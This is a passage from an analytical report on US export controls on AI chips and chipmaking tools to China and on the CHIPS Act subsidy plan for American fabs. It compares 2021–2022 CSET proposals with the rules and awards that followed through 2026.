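In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued rules that pursued goals 1 and 3 at the same time. The rules on tools were close to the plan. BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications for Chinese-owned fabs making logic chips at about 16 nm or below, and reviewed applications for foreign-owned fabs in China case by case.

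BIS went against the plan's advice on chips by requiring licences for AI chips above a performance threshold for any buyer in China, so a Chinese shopping site and a weapons laboratory faced the same restriction on Nvidia's A100. Khan had warned that broad chip controls could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry.

The United States also moved before its allies. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own equipment controls in 2023, and *Choking on Export Controls?* (Kilcrease 2025) calls this a political success and a significant milestone. But neither country matched every American restriction. For example, neither barred its citizens from working in advanced Chinese fabs.

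Nvidia responded to the 2022 threshold with the H800, a variant of its H100 that fell just outside the restrictions. BIS changed the parameters in October 2023 to catch such chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the revision kept the China-wide licensing requirement but exempted some chips for consumer products. It also extended the requirement to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

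### Reversals on chip sales

In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted even Nvidia's weakened H20 chip. It later approved limited sales, but Chinese regulators then told companies not to buy the H20. In November the administration refused to let Nvidia sell China a chip from the newer Blackwell generation. In December it decided to allow sales of the H200, the best chip of the previous generation, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20.

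Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes the resulting rule, which took effect on January 15, 2026. License applications for H200-class chips are now reviewed case by case instead of being presumptively denied. Sellers must show that American supply is sufficient and have the chips tested in the United States. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the computing power exported may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. Sellers must also rule out military users and list intended remote users in China and certain other countries.

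This brought policy closer to the 2021 plan in one respect, by reopening sales to civilian buyers with conditions on use. But by then Khan had joined the opponents of such sales. Domino Theory's *Why Nvidia's B30A Could Destroy the U.S.'s AI Advantage* identifies him as a former director of technology and national security in the Biden White House. His title does not show which rules he worked on, and similarities between his 2021 paper and later rules do not show that officials took them from it.

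The chip at issue in October 2025 was Nvidia's B30A, which would reportedly have had half the performance of the company's flagship B300 at about half the price. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) argued that the lower performance would matter little because developers connect thousands of chips together. They estimated that a Chinese laboratory would pay only about 20 percent more for a B30A cluster than an American laboratory would for an equivalent B300 cluster. They also estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. B30A sales would reduce that ratio to less than four, and in the most aggressive scenario China would gain slightly more than the United States.

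In 2021 Khan worried about particular dangerous buyers of commercial chips, whereas the 2025 paper aims to limit China's total computing power, whoever owns it. The economics had also changed. In 2021 a lost sale to China was lost revenue, but by 2025 Nvidia could expect to sell most of what TSMC could make for it. Khan's position on tools has hardly changed. The 2025 paper urges governments to bar all exports of immersion lithography machines to China, much as option 1A would have done with the broadest of the four cut-offs, 45 nm.

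The Institute for Progress, which published that paper, applied the same method to the H200 in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Chinese laboratories could match American training clusters at about 50 percent higher cost. Unrestricted sales would reduce the American advantage from between 21 and 49 times to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range is wide because the outcome depends on how much China buys and whether American developers use the 4-bit arithmetic that only the newer chips support.

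### The 2026 rule on rented chips

Until late 2026 a Chinese company could rent chips it could not legally buy. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS reminded exporters in May 2026 that they needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world. This requirement did not cover data centres in third countries that had Chinese customers but non-Chinese owners. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, was one such case. US officials were investigating it for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, and Commerce put it on its trade blacklist on November 23.

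A rule that took effect on November 19 closes much of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s or 200 B300s. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users.

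Like option 8, the 2026 rule targets only large customers. Khan had noted that renting a chip is not an export and that someone would have to find a legal tool to control it. BIS found one by controlling the chips as they enter the data centre or change use there. Khan had proposed working with the countries that host cloud providers and controlling dangerous uses, whereas the 2026 rule applies American law worldwide and also covers Chinese companies with harmless purposes. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

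### Testing the forecasts

Khan reported CSET's estimate that China would not develop commercial EUV tools for at least a decade, and might never do so. The decade ends in January 2031, and the forecast has held so far. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) refers to a reported Chinese EUV prototype, but a prototype is still far from a commercial machine. ASML sold its first EUV tool in 2010, and chipmakers could mass-produce with the technology only in 2020. The same interval would put Chinese production in the mid-2030s, though Chinese engineers may go faster because they know the technology works.

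The evidence on other tools is more favourable to China. American Affairs (2026) says the era of Chinese ascendancy in chipmaking equipment has arrived. Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of CSET also found notable gains in several kinds of tool. But in CSET's *China Lags in Chip Lithography, Influential DC Think Tank Says*, they say lithography is still "the critical chokepoint", with Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment well behind ASML and Nikon.

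A second forecast, about AI chips, appeared in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019). Khan expected China to fail for at least a decade to build a competitive lithography industry. Without imported scanners and other advanced tools, he wrote, China's fabs would eventually be limited to 90 nm at best, while leading AI chips needed 16 nm or below. So if the United States, the Netherlands and Japan withheld the equipment, China could not make such chips for roughly a decade or more.

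SMIC produces 7 nm chips in China, and *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (Khalid, 2026) reports that Huawei is building fabs in Shenzhen that aim for commercial 7 nm production as early as 2026. But the 2019 forecast remains untested because the allies never met its condition. The Dutch kept EUV machines out of China, but ASML kept selling large numbers of older lithography systems there. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* concludes that country-wide controls have stopped only the most advanced equipment, and that Chinese companies evade restrictions on particular buyers by disguising their identity.

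In 2021, Khan expected that under a 16 nm cut-off China "would fail to build more" capacity below that node. The United States adopted roughly this cut-off in 2022 and its allies followed in part, so the prediction has been partly tested. Yet the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by the Institute for Progress, expects SMIC to raise its output of processors for Huawei's AI chips about 2.75-fold between the first and last quarters of 2026. One explanation is that allied controls are incomplete, and another is that the same scanners can serve both 28 nm and 7 nm production.

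China's output of advanced chips is still small. Adamson and colleagues estimated that in 2025 American firms and their partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for logic chips at 7 nm and below. Reportedly, 5 to 20 percent of Huawei's AI chips are usable, compared with perhaps 60 to 80 percent of Nvidia's. Adjusting for this widens the gap to 170 to 180 times. At that time, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found a TSMC processor and South Korean memory, so the figures for Chinese production were largely modeled estimates of what SMIC could make. In a text published by the Hudson Institute, Feith writes that Huawei's Ascend 950PR, released in 2026, still trails Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

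### Do the controls work?

American firms object first to the cost. Nvidia said the 2025 restriction on the H20 cost it $5.5 billion. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2025) argues that the home market is too small to pay for the research that keeps such companies ahead. Licensing itself can also drive customers away, as Khan had warned. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid 2026) describes a US-China Business Council survey in which 82 percent of firms with delayed licences said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier stood ready to take the order. The council represents companies that want to sell to China, but the complaint is plausible for products that foreign companies also make.

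AI chip manufacturers cannot keep up with demand, so each chip exported to China is one fewer for American and allied customers (CNAS 2026). While the shortage lasts, a ban costs Nvidia much less than its Chinese sales figures suggest. Toolmakers, by contrast, would have to wait for fabs elsewhere to buy their machines, which Khan argued would eventually happen. He thought governments should fund the toolmakers' research in the meantime.

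Others say that controls push China to make its own equipment. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* replies that China was already trying. A 2006 state plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and the toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the Biden administration's controls. Still, the controls do seem to have changed how China pursues self-sufficiency. According to Khan's 2021 paper, only 8 percent of an initial $12.7 billion in subsidies went to equipment and materials. After the controls tightened, China's third state chip fund made equipment a priority, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*. CSET researchers add that the controls give Chinese fabs more reason to develop tools with local suppliers.

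The effect could decide how long the controls are useful. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) models strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, with H200 licences withdrawn. In that scenario, the American lead in computing power doubles from 6 to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it is 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 5 times if it grows fast. By then, China's access to chipmaking tools matters more than any US policy on finished chips.

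The reluctance of allies is therefore the most serious practical problem. Khan had planned for a Dutch refusal, but the Dutch partly cooperated, which let Chinese fabs equip themselves while the rules tightened. CNAS cites an expert who says that ASML needs to service its tools about every six months, and argues that ending this servicing would significantly degrade China's immersion scanners within a year. Khan had noted in 2021 that controls on technical data could stop such repairs. The Dutch government would have to agree to end the servicing, at a cost to its most important technology company.

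The best-known argument against the controls is based on Chinese AI models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which seemed competitive with OpenAI's o1 and which DeepSeek said had needed much less computing power. But CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* notes that DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, which were unrestricted until October 2023, and reportedly trained an earlier model on A100s stockpiled before the 2022 rules. R1 is therefore poor evidence of what a Chinese developer can do without American chips. It does suggest that the 2022 threshold was badly drawn, and that a large lead in hardware may produce only a modest lead in models. American developers can also copy efficient methods, and they have more chips to run them on.

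## Will Hunt's 2022 plan for chip factories in the United States

Export controls restrict what China can buy but don't secure America's own chip supply. Nvidia, AMD and Apple design many of the world's best chips but depend on fabs in Taiwan and South Korea to make them. An earthquake or a Chinese attack on Taiwan could stop most of that production, and in 2021 no American factory could have replaced it.

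The American share of the world's fab capacity fell from about 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Hunt proposed a way to reverse the decline in *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022). He used an industry estimate of 12 percent for the overall American share. The share for leading-edge 5 nm logic was zero.

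Hunt put Taiwan's share of 5 nm capacity at roughly 85 percent and South Korea's at 15 percent, but the capacity table in his appendix gives different shares. Taiwan has 360,000 of the 538,875 wafers a month listed there, or 67 percent, and South Korea has 31 percent. That is still a dangerous concentration, but it leaves about twice as much capacity outside Taiwan as the 85 percent estimate does.

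### Which chips to subsidise

Congress had authorised factory subsidies in January 2021 but had not yet provided the money. Hunt expected $39 billion, with $2 billion reserved for older technology, and asked how the Commerce Department should spend the other $37 billion. He cited an industry study estimating that even $50 billion would raise the American share of capacity by only one or two percentage points. He therefore wanted to concentrate the money on the chips whose loss would do the most damage.

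Hunt gave leading-edge logic chips top priority. Sales of logic chips for sensitive uses came to $34 billion in 2019, more than for any other type of chip, and Taiwan dominated production of the newest ones. Hunt acknowledges that his definition of "sensitive" is loose. It covers cars, medical devices and every kind of server, so a server that hosts video games counts the same as a supercomputer. His sales data also combine old and new logic chips.

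DRAM was Hunt's second priority. South Korea had half of the world's DRAM capacity, and Taiwan and China brought the total to nearly 93 percent. The United States had 1.4 percent, none of it advanced. Even Micron, the only large American producer, had almost all its advanced DRAM capacity in Japan and Taiwan. But Hunt thought South Korea faced less danger than Taiwan, and a buyer who loses one DRAM supplier can usually switch to another.

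Hunt gave older logic chips third priority, even though a shortage of them was disrupting car production when he wrote. China and Taiwan had almost two-thirds of the capacity, but Germany, Japan and South Korea could help to build more. Delay would also cost less for older chips than for leading-edge ones. Hunt estimated that a subsidy of about $1.7 billion would bring a 22 nm fab to the United States. For a leading-edge fab, he expected the subsidy needed to rise from $3–5 billion to more than $10 billion within ten years, and by then the country might be unable to catch up at all.

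### Where the $23 billion comes from

Hunt recommended at least $23 billion for leading-edge logic, which he said would meet all American demand through about 2027. He started his estimate with TSMC, which had added about 250,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity over four years, or 125,000 for each two-year node. He assumed that TSMC made half of the world's leading-edge chips, and so estimated that the world needed 250,000 wafers a month of new capacity per node in 2021, rising by 5 percent a year. He assigned a quarter of this new capacity to the United States and assumed that each fab would process 35,000 wafers a month.

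| | 3 nm (2023) | 2 nm (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| New capacity the world needs (wafers a month) | 276,000 | 303,000 |
| American quarter | 69,000 | 76,000 |
| Fabs required | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Subsidy per fab | $5 billion | $6 billion |
| **Total subsidy** | **$10 billion** | **$13 billion** |

The subsidy covers about a fifth of the cost of building and equipping each fab, and is meant to make an American site competitive with one in Taiwan. Investors have long worried that higher American costs would hurt TSMC. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the first Arizona fab now contributes to the company's profits.

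The least certain input is the American share of demand, which Hunt put at a quarter. That is the country's share of spending on all chips, and he applied it to leading-edge wafers because he had no better figure. He said it could be too high or too low. His assumption of 5 percent growth has held up less well. According to the Congressional Research Service, world chip sales in March 2026 were 79 percent higher than a year earlier. Higher memory prices account for part of the increase, but four fabs planned around 5 percent growth are unlikely to meet all American demand in 2027.

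The $23 billion also pays for only two nodes. Kannan and Feldgoise, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2022, warned that Congress would probably have to pay again to keep leading-edge production in the country. Hunt had already estimated that meeting full demand at the next node, due around 2028, would take another $20 billion or so. Congress could instead aim to meet a third of demand for ten years, but he calculated that this would cost about as much as meeting all of it for five, because smaller production runs cost more per wafer.

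Hunt then divided the fabs among companies. An Intel fab can't readily make a chip designed for TSMC's process, so one company's spare capacity is little help to another's customers in an emergency. He used sales of phones, tablets, computers and servers to estimate that TSMC made 55 percent of the leading-edge chips Americans used, Intel 25 percent and Samsung 20 percent. He therefore assigned two fabs to TSMC and one each to Intel and Samsung. The method is a poor guide to AI demand because it counts a server full of large GPUs the same as a tablet.

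Another $5–10 billion would go to one DRAM fab with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month, the smallest size that makes economic sense. It would add about 6 percent to world DRAM capacity, enough for the most critical uses. The last $4–9 billion would pay for two to five fabs that make older types of logic chips.

### Workers and permits

*Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High-Skilled Foreign Talent* (Hunt, 2022) estimates that eight new fabs would employ about 27,000 people, with 3,000 at each of seven logic fabs and 6,000 at one DRAM fab. The logic figure may be high, since TSMC expects its first three Arizona fabs to employ 6,000 people in total.

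Hunt estimated that at least 3,500 of the new workers would have to be foreign-born, whether they came from abroad or already lived in the country. He based the estimate on the share of non-citizens in the existing chip workforce. He thought the actual number was probably higher, because engineers learn much of what they need on the job from experienced colleagues, and most people who had run a leading-edge fab lived in Taiwan or South Korea. He proposed a capped visa for these experienced workers, along with more training for Americans.

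A labour shortage did delay TSMC, though it began with a different group of workers. In July 2023 the company postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough people who knew how to install the equipment. Its plan to bring in Taiwanese workers angered local construction unions, and the two sides reached an agreement that December. The fab still started volume production in late 2024.

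John VerWey, a consultant to CSET, looked at construction times in *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021). In the 1990s an American fab took an average of 665 days from the start of construction to production. In the 2010s the average was 918 days, compared with 642 in Taiwan and 675 in China. Over the same period the number of new American fabs fell from 55 to 22 per decade, while China's rose from 14 to 95. VerWey blamed part of the delay on environmental and other permits and called for faster reviews.

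His numbers are weak evidence for that explanation because they leave out the time spent getting permits before construction. They could equally reflect a lack of experienced builders. Still, Congress exempted some subsidised fabs from federal environmental review in 2024. The exemption did not cover Micron's project in New York, where the company planned to fill more than 200 acres of wetlands.

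### What Congress paid for

Congress provided the $39 billion in August 2022. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded up to $30.7 billion of it to 19 companies, along with $5.5 billion in loans. The table compares Hunt's plan with those awards, with dollar amounts estimated from the Congressional Research Service's percentages.

| Type of chip | Hunt's plan | Awards, excluding loans |
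|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | At least $23 billion (62%) | $18.1 billion (59%) |
| Memory | $5–10 billion (14–27%) | $6.1 billion (20%) |
| Older chips | $4–9 billion (11–24%) | $3.1 billion (10%) |
| Other projects | None | $3.4 billion (11%) |

The Commerce Department's priorities were almost the same as Hunt's. CSET had sent the department its ranking in *Recommendations to the U.S. Department of Commerce*, but the resemblance does not prove that officials followed it. They divided the money among companies differently than Hunt proposed. Intel received the largest grant, $7.9 billion, while TSMC received a grant of about $6.6 billion and a $5 billion loan. Hunt would have funded twice as many fabs for TSMC as for Intel.

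The law also created a tax credit, which Hunt's budget left out. The credit initially covered 25 percent of the cost of building and equipping a fab, and Congress later raised it to 35 percent. On a $24 billion fab, it could be worth up to $8.4 billion, more than the $5 billion grant that Hunt thought sufficient. The credit makes it hard to tell how much the grants achieved. To qualify for it, a company must begin construction before December 31, 2026. As Hunt expected, Congress has to decide whether to pay again.

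In August 2025 the Trump administration changed the terms of Intel's award, agreeing to release $8.9 billion in exchange for a 9.9 percent stake in the company. Intel no longer has to meet the construction milestones attached to its original grant. Taxpayers may profit from the shares, but the government gave up its main way to make Intel build on schedule.

The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and the CHIPS Act* (2023) describes new government funding for chipmakers in East Asia as partly a reaction to the American law. Kannan and Feldgoise had warned of a subsidy race among allies. Hunt shared their concern and wanted the United States to find out how much Taiwan and South Korea were paying their chipmakers, then coordinate with both governments. But he proposed doing this over the longer term, after the United States had offered its own subsidies, so his plan would have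 done little to prevent the first round of competing subsidies.

The U.S. government has since relied more on trade pressure. In July 2026, TSMC raised its planned Arizona investment by $100 billion to $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits a U.S. trade deal with Taiwan made that January. TSMC's chairman also cited strong demand from American customers.

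### The fabs in late 2026

TSMC has made the most progress. Its first Phoenix fab has been producing 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024, and the company says its yields there are comparable to those in Taiwan. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), Apple expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona this year. TSMC does not publish the fab's output in wafers. Its stated goal for the whole site is "tens of thousands" of wafers a month, while the two TSMC fabs in Hunt's plan would have processed 70,000.

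The second fab should begin volume production of 3 nm chips in the second half of 2027. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that TSMC moved the date forward from 2028 because American customers wanted chips sooner. A third fab should be making 2 nm chips by the end of the decade. TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab on December 4, less than four weeks before the tax credit's deadline, and has not said when it will open.

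Hunt wanted 3 nm production in the United States by 2023 and 2 nm by 2025. TSMC is about four years behind his timetable at 3 nm. The delay matters because his plan was to keep the country at the leading edge, and AMD is already selling server processors made with TSMC's 2 nm process, which TSMC does not yet use in Arizona.

Intel began producing its own processors in Arizona in late 2025 on 18A, which it classes as a 2 nm process. Its larger project, in Ohio, has slipped from 2026 to 2030. Intel said in 2025 that it might cancel the Ohio fab if it could not find enough outside customers, though construction was continuing in June 2026. Hunt assumed there would be demand for Intel's chips, so his plan did not address a shortage of customers.

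Samsung intended to open its fab in Taylor, Texas, in 2024, then postponed full production to 2025 and missed that date too. Micron began construction in New York in January 2026 and has delayed the opening of its first fab there from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030. It is also building in Idaho. The United States still depends on Asia for most of its advanced DRAM, including the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips.

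### Could they replace Taiwan in a crisis?

Hunt's four logic fabs would have covered only part of the loss, even if companies had built them all on time. Together they would have processed about 145,000 wafers a month, slightly less than Taiwan's 5 nm capacity in 2021. Only half of that capacity would have been at TSMC, the manufacturer Nvidia, AMD and Apple would have needed.

Hunt's plan would only partly replace Taiwan's chip production. He estimated American demand by counting the chips that people and businesses in the United States use, so the estimate excludes those in an iPhone sold in China. In a crisis, Apple and Nvidia would still lose much of their foreign sales. Foreign buyers would also compete for the American fabs' output, and some of it would leave the country unless Washington restricted exports.

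The outlook for AI chips is better in one respect, because they use little of the world's advanced logic capacity. Khan and Mann's cost model uses a figure of 71 large chips per wafer. At that rate, a fab processing 20,000 wafers a month could make about 17 million chips a year, before subtracting defective ones. One busy Arizona fab might therefore supply much of the silicon that American AI developers need.

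But those chips also need advanced packaging, and TSMC's packaging lines for AI chips are in Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes a small city there that is becoming one of the world's largest packaging bases. TSMC began early construction of its first packaging plant in Arizona only this year. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) cites a report that two plants will open by 2028, when the packaging firm Amkor also plans to start production nearby.

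Hunt noted that the United States would need packaging plants, but he left that subject to other CSET research and gave the plants no share of the $37 billion. If Taiwan's packaging plants stopped work before those in Arizona opened, TSMC could keep making AI processors in Phoenix but would have almost nowhere to package them.
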